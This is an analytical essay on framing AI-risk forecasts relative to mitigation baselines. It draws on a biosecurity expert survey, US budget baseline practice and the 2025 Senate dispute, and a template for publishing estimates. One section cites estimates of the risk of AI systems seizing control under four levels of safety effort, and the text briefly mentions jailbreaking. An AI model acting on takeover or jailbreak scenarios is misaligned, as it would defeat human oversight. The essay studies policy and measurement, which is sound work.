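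|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% |

The Institute's post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the safeguards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary, so that nobody else could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get round a model's restrictions. The major economies would require makers of custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders for anything suspicious.

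With these safeguards, the risk in the influenza scenario was less than a third as high, and the experts thought they would remove most of the danger that AI added. On the experts' median figures, the safeguards would lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on a calculation like this.

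The 0.85 points may be too low. The Institute's summary attaches no assumption about safeguards to the 1.25%, so experts who thought governments might adopt them anyway had reason to allow for that. If so, 1.25% is partly an average of the risk with the safeguards and the risk without them. The arithmetic that recovers an untreated heart-attack risk from a mixed one works here too. If the experts gave the safeguards a 20% chance of being in place, the risk without them would be about 1.5%. If they gave them a 50% chance, it would be 2.1%. (These are illustrations, since the median answers of a group need not fit together like one person's estimates.)

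### How the 0.3% went out of date

The 0.3% is an all-things-considered estimate, and it depends on how quickly participants expected AI to improve as well as on mitigation. The median participant expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

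Most participants had therefore estimated the 2028 risk assuming that AI would probably still lack this ability. Readers given only the 0.3% would have known that the estimate was out of date, but not by how much. The conditional estimate shows that the median expert would have raised it to about 1.5%. People who quote a low number as a reason to relax may be relying on a forecast of slow progress as well as one of good behaviour.

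The fivefold increase could be too large, because a model that does well on a written test may not help much in a laboratory. The organisation Active Site later ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic would only double.

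### What a named safeguard makes possible

The Institute's questions left the experts less to imagine than the Delphi wording did. Two experts asked about order screening are thinking about the same policy, so if one gives a much larger fall in risk than the other, the difference is more likely to reflect a disagreement about how well the policy would work.

People can also check whether the named policy exists. In the United States, order screening was voluntary for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts how, in 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. An industry group promoted screening, but the federal government published guidance only twice in ten years and had no way to enforce it. The Biden administration then made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, and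 an executive order by President Trump put more emphasis on enforcement. A condition on federal funding is weaker than the legal requirement in the Institute's question, so an American official could see that the 0.4% did not yet apply to the United States. Nobody could check in the same way whether governments had made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

An official can look up the cost of a named policy and weigh it against the fall in risk. For example, screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids involves comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of about 95 pence per order for the customer check, for roughly gene-length orders, though it also describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

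"Additional" mitigation means additional to whatever people were doing in late 2025, so the Delphi estimates become harder to use with every new law or broken promise, whereas the meaning of "a legal requirement to screen orders" stays the same. If governments introduced the whole set of safeguards and later considered repealing it, the Institute's two figures for the influenza scenario would also give them a rough estimate of the risk that repeal would restore. A government that kept the screening law but let companies release their models for download would need a different estimate, because the 0.4% figure is for all the safeguards together.

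The Institute also largely avoided a problem in its 2023 follow-up study, whose participants treated new regulation as a sign of danger. In this survey, the experts first assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and then compared the risk with and without safeguards. Because AI is equally capable in both cases, a new law is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI has become, though it might still suggest that someone had attempted an attack.

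The survey gains this precision by covering less. It can't show the value of alignment research or government safety institutes, and a reader who generalised from it would be guessing. Even the safeguards it names are not fully specified, since companies can adopt measures against jailbreaking that work badly. The Delphi study covered far more of AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues would have needed a much longer survey to specify a package of policies for each of the 24 risks.

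### The objection that AI has no clean baseline

Some people doubt that anyone can describe AI without mitigation at all. Malcolm Sharpe, who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, was the reader who compared AI with asteroids. He agreed that a policymaker needs to know what difference an action would make. His argument was that for AI there is nothing suitable to compare the action with:

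1. Asteroids are a natural danger, so a forecaster can estimate the risk from them by leaving human activity out.
2. Climate change comes from human activity, but people who had no incentive to limit it wouldn't worry about their own emissions, so a world without mitigation is still easy to describe.
3. Leaving human activity out of a forecast about AI leaves no AI, and so no risk.
4. Forecasters therefore imagine that AI becomes more capable while safety stands still.
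5. That is unrealistic, because companies make their systems controllable and reliable as a normal part of building a good product.
6. AI therefore has no "well-defined no-mitigation baseline", and probabilities of catastrophe are useless for policy.

Sharpe makes the climate case sound simpler than it is. Researchers disagree by about a degree over how warm a world without climate policy would become. People also have private reasons to burn less fuel, such as saving money, but climate modellers can leave those reasons in place when they describe a world without climate policy.

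AI forecasters can similarly use a baseline that includes all the control companies would build in to please their customers, and leaves out only the mitigation that depends on something else, such as regulation, publicly funded research or a developer's conscience. The risk in that scenario would be difficult to estimate, but the scenario isn't absurd, and it is roughly what a government would get if it stopped trying to make AI safer.

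Neither survey asked about the scenario Sharpe rejects, a world with no mitigation. In the Delphi study, ordinary product development is an existing practice and so belongs to both scenarios. But his objection does point to a remaining problem, which is that the two scenarios can be hard to tell apart. If a company trains its next model to follow instructions more faithfully because customers complained about the last one, that could count as business as usual or as an additional mitigation against misalignment, and the survey left each expert to decide which.

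This problem affects the biological survey much less. Screening DNA orders isn't part of building an AI system, so it can't be a by-product of building a good one. Developers do have commercial reasons to keep their models proprietary and to prevent jailbreaking scandals, but the question about proprietary models concerned a legal requirement, and a world without that law can still include every company that would keep its models proprietary voluntarily.

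The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Customers want an AI system that does what they ask, and some of them want to write malware or grow a virus. A more obedient system does nothing to stop them and could help them. Protection against misuse therefore has to come largely from sources other than demand for a controllable product, and a world without that protection is fairly easy to imagine.

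Even where customers want safety, demand for a good product doesn't guarantee enough of it. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to work on safety bears the burden alone, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. One of their experts expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm likely, as car and chemical manufacturers have done with their products. These are the opinions of a worried group, not measurements, but they describe mitigation that ordinary business would leave undone and that a forecaster could treat separately.

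Sharpe's objection is strongest against estimates that remove all mitigation at once. Shah's estimate of 33% to 70% is for a world in which nobody addresses AI's problems, so companies don't even fix faults that annoy their customers. The estimate can show how much Shah thinks all the effort matters together, but no government could bring about that world by cutting a budget.

This objection also applies, to some extent, to the Delphi figures for misalignment, the danger behind many forecasts of extinction. Work that makes an AI system do what its users want can be both safety research and product development, and the same team may do both. The fall from 17% to 9% therefore depends heavily on which work each expert assumed would happen anyway.

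## How to write the assumption into a forecast

In the Delphi study, each expert had to decide what "business as usual" meant. Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills before the US Congress, have much less freedom. When they project federal taxes, spending and deficits ten years ahead, they must use assumptions set by law. AI forecasters could copy some of this practice, though a dispute in 2025 showed that politicians can still choose a different assumption from the fixed one.

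### Budget projections that assume current law

CBO's main projection, the baseline, is its best estimate of what would happen if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. By statute, it leaves out forecasts of future changes in law. CBO (2026) adds that its analysts don't try to predict court rulings or unusual changes in administrative policy either. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) says this conditional estimate is "not intended to be a prediction".

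Predicting what Congress will do would be awkward for CBO, because members of Congress read its projections. If CBO expected a tax rise and projected a small deficit, members might decide they didn't need to raise taxes, which would make the forecast wrong. A projection that assumes unchanged laws can't go wrong in this way.

Analysts who forecast under "current law" still need rules for laws that expire. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules into statutes, according to CBO's guide to them. For programmes that Congress funds year by year, a 1985 act requires CBO to assume that funding keeps pace with inflation. CBO also generally assumes that expiring benefit programmes will continue but that expiring tax cuts will end on schedule. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* points out that the resulting baseline differs in several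 ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws.

The baseline in CBO (2024), for example, assumed that funding for infrastructure and gun safety would continue and rise with inflation, although Congress had provided it only until 2026. Without that assumption, projected spending up to 2034 would have been $267 billion lower. A reader who took "current law" literally would have thought the projection excluded that $267 billion, even though CBO had stated its rule for extending funding.

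The same report estimated the effect of ten alternative assumptions, and the table shows four of them. The primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, came to $7.4 trillion over the ten years on the baseline.

| Alternative assumption | Change in primary deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Congress extends the individual tax cuts of 2017 | +$3.3 trillion |
| Most year-by-year funding grows as fast as the economy after 2025 | +$1.2 trillion |
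| The infrastructure and gun-safety money ends on schedule | −$0.3 trillion |
| Congress freezes most year-by-year funding at its 2025 level | −$1.5 trillion |

Readers who doubted that Congress would let the tax cuts expire could add $3.3 trillion to the baseline, plus about $0.5 trillion in interest. The baseline didn't include a prediction of what Congress would do, so readers didn't have to trust CBO's judgment on that. CBO says its estimates leave out any effect of each change on the economy.

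A conditional projection is harder to check than a prediction. CBO compares its figures with the actual budget after each fiscal year, but laws have often changed by then, so the deficit can be far from the projection even if the analysts made no mistake. Similarly, RCP8.5 wasn't wrong just because emissions grew more slowly than it assumed.

### How the Senate changed the baseline in 2025

Most of the individual tax cuts of 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Republicans wanted to make them permanent through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Under Senate rules, such a bill can't increase deficits beyond its first ten years, but permanent tax cuts would increase them when measured against CBO's baseline.

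As Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham used a different baseline. In the committee's press statement *Chairman Graham*, he announced that "current policy will be the budget baseline regarding taxation" and that section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act gave him the authority to decide this. That baseline assumed that tax cuts already in force would continue, so extending them would be counted as costing nothing.

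CBO scored the bill both ways, and the table gives its estimates. Those for the tax section of the Senate bill come from *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (Swagel, 2025). Those for the whole Senate bill come from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and those for the final law come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

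| | Effect on ten-year deficits, current-law baseline | Effect on ten-year deficits, current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tax section of the Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Saves $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $0.5 trillion |
| Final law | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $0.4 trillion |

In each row the baselines differ by about $3.8 trillion, although people would pay the same taxes under the bill either way. The choice of baseline also affected whether the bill was allowed. Swagel, who directs CBO, wrote that the tax section would increase deficits after 2034 on CBO's baseline but not on the Senate's.

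Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, objected. According to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget*, the presiding Republican senator ruled that the Senate had to rely on the committee's figures, and senators rejected Merkley's appeal 53 to 47.

Graham said that earlier chairmen had also used section 312. Merkley replied in the Congressional Record (2025) that they had used it for narrow, often bipartisan corrections, and never for a reconciliation bill. The largest example he gave a figure for was a rule for childcare and pre-kindergarten legislation that affected $18 billion over ten years, and nobody ever used it. The 2025 change was about 200 times as large.

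The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Russ Vought, the White House budget director, argued that CBO's method was the misleading one because it didn't assume that current tax law would continue. He had a point about consistency, since CBO does assume that most expiring benefit programmes will continue. As a result, renewing a tax cut appears to add a cost that renewing one of those programmes doesn't.

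Senators were deciding whether to pass the bill, and the tax cuts would expire if Congress passed nothing, so the current-law figure came closer to measuring the effect of their decision. The current-policy figure assumed the tax cuts would continue either way, so it left out the cost of continuing them. An AI forecast that assumes continued safety work likewise can't show how much that work reduces risk.

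People can also exploit a fixed baseline. A tax cut with an expiry date looks cheap under a current-law baseline, because CBO counts its cost only until it expires. If Congress switches to a current-policy baseline when the date arrives, extending the tax cut looks free. Neither estimate includes the cost of the later years. The American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten of the 2025 law's temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion.

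A forecast of risk under "existing practices" could hide the loss of AI safety work. Suppose a company drops a voluntary safety test between two surveys about risk under "existing practices". The first survey's baseline includes the test and the second's doesn't, so neither shows the effect of dropping it. Restoring the test would then count as additional mitigation. Forecasters can prevent this by dating the baseline (for example, "the laws and published company policies in force on 1 October 2026") and by continuing to report risk under the old baseline after practices change.

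The Senate used a different baseline from CBO's, but CBO published its own figure alongside the Senate's, and newspapers reported CBO's figure. CBO also itemises its revisions. In February 2026, it projected that deficits for 2026–2035 would be $1.4 trillion larger than it had projected a year earlier (CBO 2026). The 2025 law added $4.7 trillion, including its effects on the economy and interest payments, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion and smaller changes accounted for the rest. A reader who saw only the total would have badly underestimated the law's effect. AI forecasters could itemise their revisions in the same way, so that readers know how much of a fall in estimated risk came from better precautions and how much from learning that AI was less dangerous than previously thought.

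### AI estimates for several levels of effort

No law sets the assumptions for AI forecasts, but forecasters can define their own levels of political will. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this in 2025 for the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. He labelled four plans A to D, from the one with the most political will to the one with the least.

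| Plan | Political will | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong agreement that allows a long slowdown | 7% |
| B | The US government makes buying time for its AI companies a top security priority | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends much of its lead over rivals on safety, with little government help | 20% |
| D | The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, though a few of its staff work on it | 45% |

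On these numbers, moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and moving from C to A lowers it by another 13. A forecaster who held these views and thought C and D were equally likely, with nothing else possible, would publish 32.5%. Readers of that figure couldn't tell how much the risk depended on one company's attitude. Plan D still includes some safety work, so its 45% isn't the risk with no safety work.

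In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a different "Plan A", which is a scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a description of the best course the group could devise and what would follow, not as a prediction. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, but it has other countries behave as they naturally would, so the group had to argue that China would plausibly agree to joint regulation. Separating assumptions from predictions makes the scenario easier to criticise. Someone who thinks that China would refuse disagrees with a prediction, but someone who thinks that America will choose badly does not, because the scenario only assumes good American choices.

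Forecasting platforms also ask conditional questions. Metaculus, where volunteers forecast public events, has paired questions that ask how likely an outcome is if a condition is met and if it isn't. Once the answer is known, the platform scores only the forecasts for the case that occurred. The condition can be an event rather than a policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026, asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The survey also asked a question that assumed such an event had happened.

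A similar pair of questions about mitigation would ask for the risk of catastrophe if governments cut safety work and the risk if they don't. The answers could be accurate and still mislead readers about whether the cuts raise or lower the risk.

### Why cutting can look safer than keeping

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. Suppose also that governments have some idea which is true, so they rarely cut mitigation if AI is dangerous and often cut it if AI is fairly safe. These figures are invented.

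| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments cut mitigation | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they cut | 40% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 15% | 0.5% |

Cutting safety work makes catastrophe more likely in both columns. Among 1,000 possible worlds with these proportions, AI would be dangerous in 200 and fairly safe in 800.

Governments cut mitigation in 20 of the dangerous worlds and 400 of the safe ones. Catastrophe follows in 8 of those 20 and 4 of those 400, or 12 out of 420 (2.9%). Governments keep mitigation in the other 180 dangerous worlds and the other 400 safe ones. Catastrophe follows in 27 of those 180 and 2 of those 400, or 29 out of 580 (5.0%).

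A forecaster who understands all this will put the risk at 2.9% if governments cut safety work and 5.0% if they don't. Both forecasts are right, and a platform that rewards accuracy will reward them. But anyone who uses them to choose a policy will conclude that cutting safety work lowers the risk.

The worlds with cuts look safer because governments mostly make cuts where AI is safe anyway. To find the effect of cutting, we have to apply the cut to all 1,000 worlds. Catastrophe then happens in 80 of the dangerous worlds and 8 of the safe ones, or 8.8% overall. If governments keep mitigation everywhere, it happens in 30 of the dangerous worlds and 4 of the safe ones, or 3.4%. Cutting therefore adds 5.4 percentage points of risk, although the conditional forecasts seem to show that it removes 2.1.

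Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can also make hospital look more dangerous than home, because doctors admit the sickest patients. The first section's formula would give an all-things-considered risk of 5.7%, but the correct figure here is 4.1% (41 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds). The formula doesn't hold in this case because the level of mitigation is strong evidence of how dangerous AI is.

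Greenblatt's figures could also understate or overstate the benefit of an international agreement. Political will might be strongest in worlds where AI has already done frightening things. Worlds with an agreement would then be more dangerous than average, and the agreement would reduce risk by more than the fall from 45% to 7% suggests. But political will might instead be strongest where governments are generally competent, and their competence would then explain some of the fall.

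Careful wording of the question can reduce the problem. A forecaster can ask for the risk "if someone chose to cut mitigation and nothing else about the world differed beforehand", which is what r(m) means. The question can also specify the level of danger first, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its survey about epidemics. In the invented example, asking about dangerous and safe AI separately would show that cutting mitigation raises the risk in both cases. Forecasters should avoid asking for the risk "if mitigation fails", because mitigation is most likely to fail where the danger is greatest, so a high answer is little evidence of what a cut would do.

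These better questions are harder to score, because if governments keep mitigation, nobody observes what would have happened had they cut it.

### A template for publishing an estimate

The following template is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. It asks a forecaster to publish five things:

1. The event and the date by which it would happen.
2. The levels of mitigation considered, and how likely each one is.
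3. The risk if someone cut mitigation, kept it or increased it, with nothing else different beforehand.
4. The reasons for the estimate that don't depend on mitigation.
5. One sentence that remains accurate when people quote it alone.

Suppose that a forecaster has written, "There is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100." Using the template, the forecaster might publish this instead:

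| Item | Rewritten estimate |
|---|---|
| Event and date | AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100 |
| Mitigation and its probability | 20% that people cut it, 60% that they keep it, 20% that they increase it |
| Risk at each level | 3% if cut, 0.6% if kept, 0.2% if increased |
| Reasons that don't depend on mitigation | AI able to do this may not exist by 2100, and isolated communities would be hard to reach |
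| Sentence to quote | "Cutting present AI precautions would raise the risk of human extinction by 2100 from about 0.6% to about 3%." |

The forecaster also has to define the three levels. "Kept" could mean that the laws and published company policies of 1 October 2026 stay in force, and that companies update their tests as their systems improve. "Cut" could mean that governments repeal those laws and stop funding safety research, while companies keep only the precautions that their customers pay for. "Increased" could mean that everything under "kept" continues and the law also requires independent tests before release. A government considering a smaller change, such as closing one institute, would need a separate estimate.

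The forecaster's view hasn't changed. The three risks, weighted by their probabilities, still average to 1%, because this forecaster thinks the level of mitigation is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. If it were, the risks needn't average to the headline figure, and the forecaster should say so. But the rewritten version shows that three-fifths of the 1% comes from the one-in-five chance that people cut mitigation. Anyone citing the original 1% in favour of cutting mitigation would now have to explain away a fivefold increase in risk.

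The fourth item helps people who favour cuts. The reasons listed there lower the risk at every level and explain why it is only 3% even after a cut. A forecaster who thinks that precautions achieve nothing could put all of their reasons there and offer a different sentence to quote: "Cutting present AI precautions would leave the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%." An opponent of regulation could quote that sentence without error, and would find it much more useful than the bare 1%.

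The wording of the quotable sentence matters because people shorten what they quote. If the forecaster wrote "0.6% if precautions continue, and 3% if they don't", someone could quote only the part before the comma, or just "0.6%". The sentence in the table is harder to shorten this way because its subject is cutting safety work and its verb is "raise".

### What the template would cost

Forecasters would have to estimate six numbers instead of one. The risk after a cut may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on conditions the forecaster doesn't expect. An all-things-considered estimate partly hides this difficulty, since anyone who publishes a 1% risk estimate has either made some judgment about future mitigation or forgotten about it. Survey organizers could limit the extra work by giving the full template to only a random subset of participants.

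More numbers can also give an impression of knowledge that nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that six unjustified probabilities are no better than one. The template doesn't make any of them more reliable, so a forecaster who can't defend 0.6% can't defend 3% either. Rounding helps. A forecaster who trusts the ratio more than the levels could also report only that a cut would multiply the risk by roughly five. Someone who rejects numerical estimates could still fill in the first and fourth items and describe in words what they expect people to do about the danger.

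Advocates can manipulate the template too. A forecaster who wants more safety funding could describe a cut so extreme that no government would make it, and quote the frightening result. One who wants less could assume that most precautions would continue anyway, so that a cut seems to change little. The Senate dispute suggests that people will fight over the baseline whenever the stakes are high enough. Survey organisers should define the levels before anyone answers, and people on both sides of the policy argument could check the definitions. If critics prefer another baseline, the organisers can publish results for both, as CBO did.

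Readers may also ignore the conditions, however carefully a forecaster states them. Shah's 90% lost part of its condition within one blog post, and some researchers who used RCP8.5 overlooked its assumptions. The budget case is a little better. Bloomberg Government's headline gave the $3.3 trillion without naming a baseline, but the article named it in the second paragraph and then gave the other result. The Washington Examiner explained both baselines. Budget reporters had good reason to explain the baseline, because it had itself become news.

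These are anecdotes, and an experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give some people the 1% figure alone, others the full template, and others only its quotable sentence. A week later, they could ask everyone what the risk was and what would happen to it if governments cut safety work. If people who had read the template remembered only "0.6%", the template would have made the error worse, because they would be misusing an even lower number in the same way.
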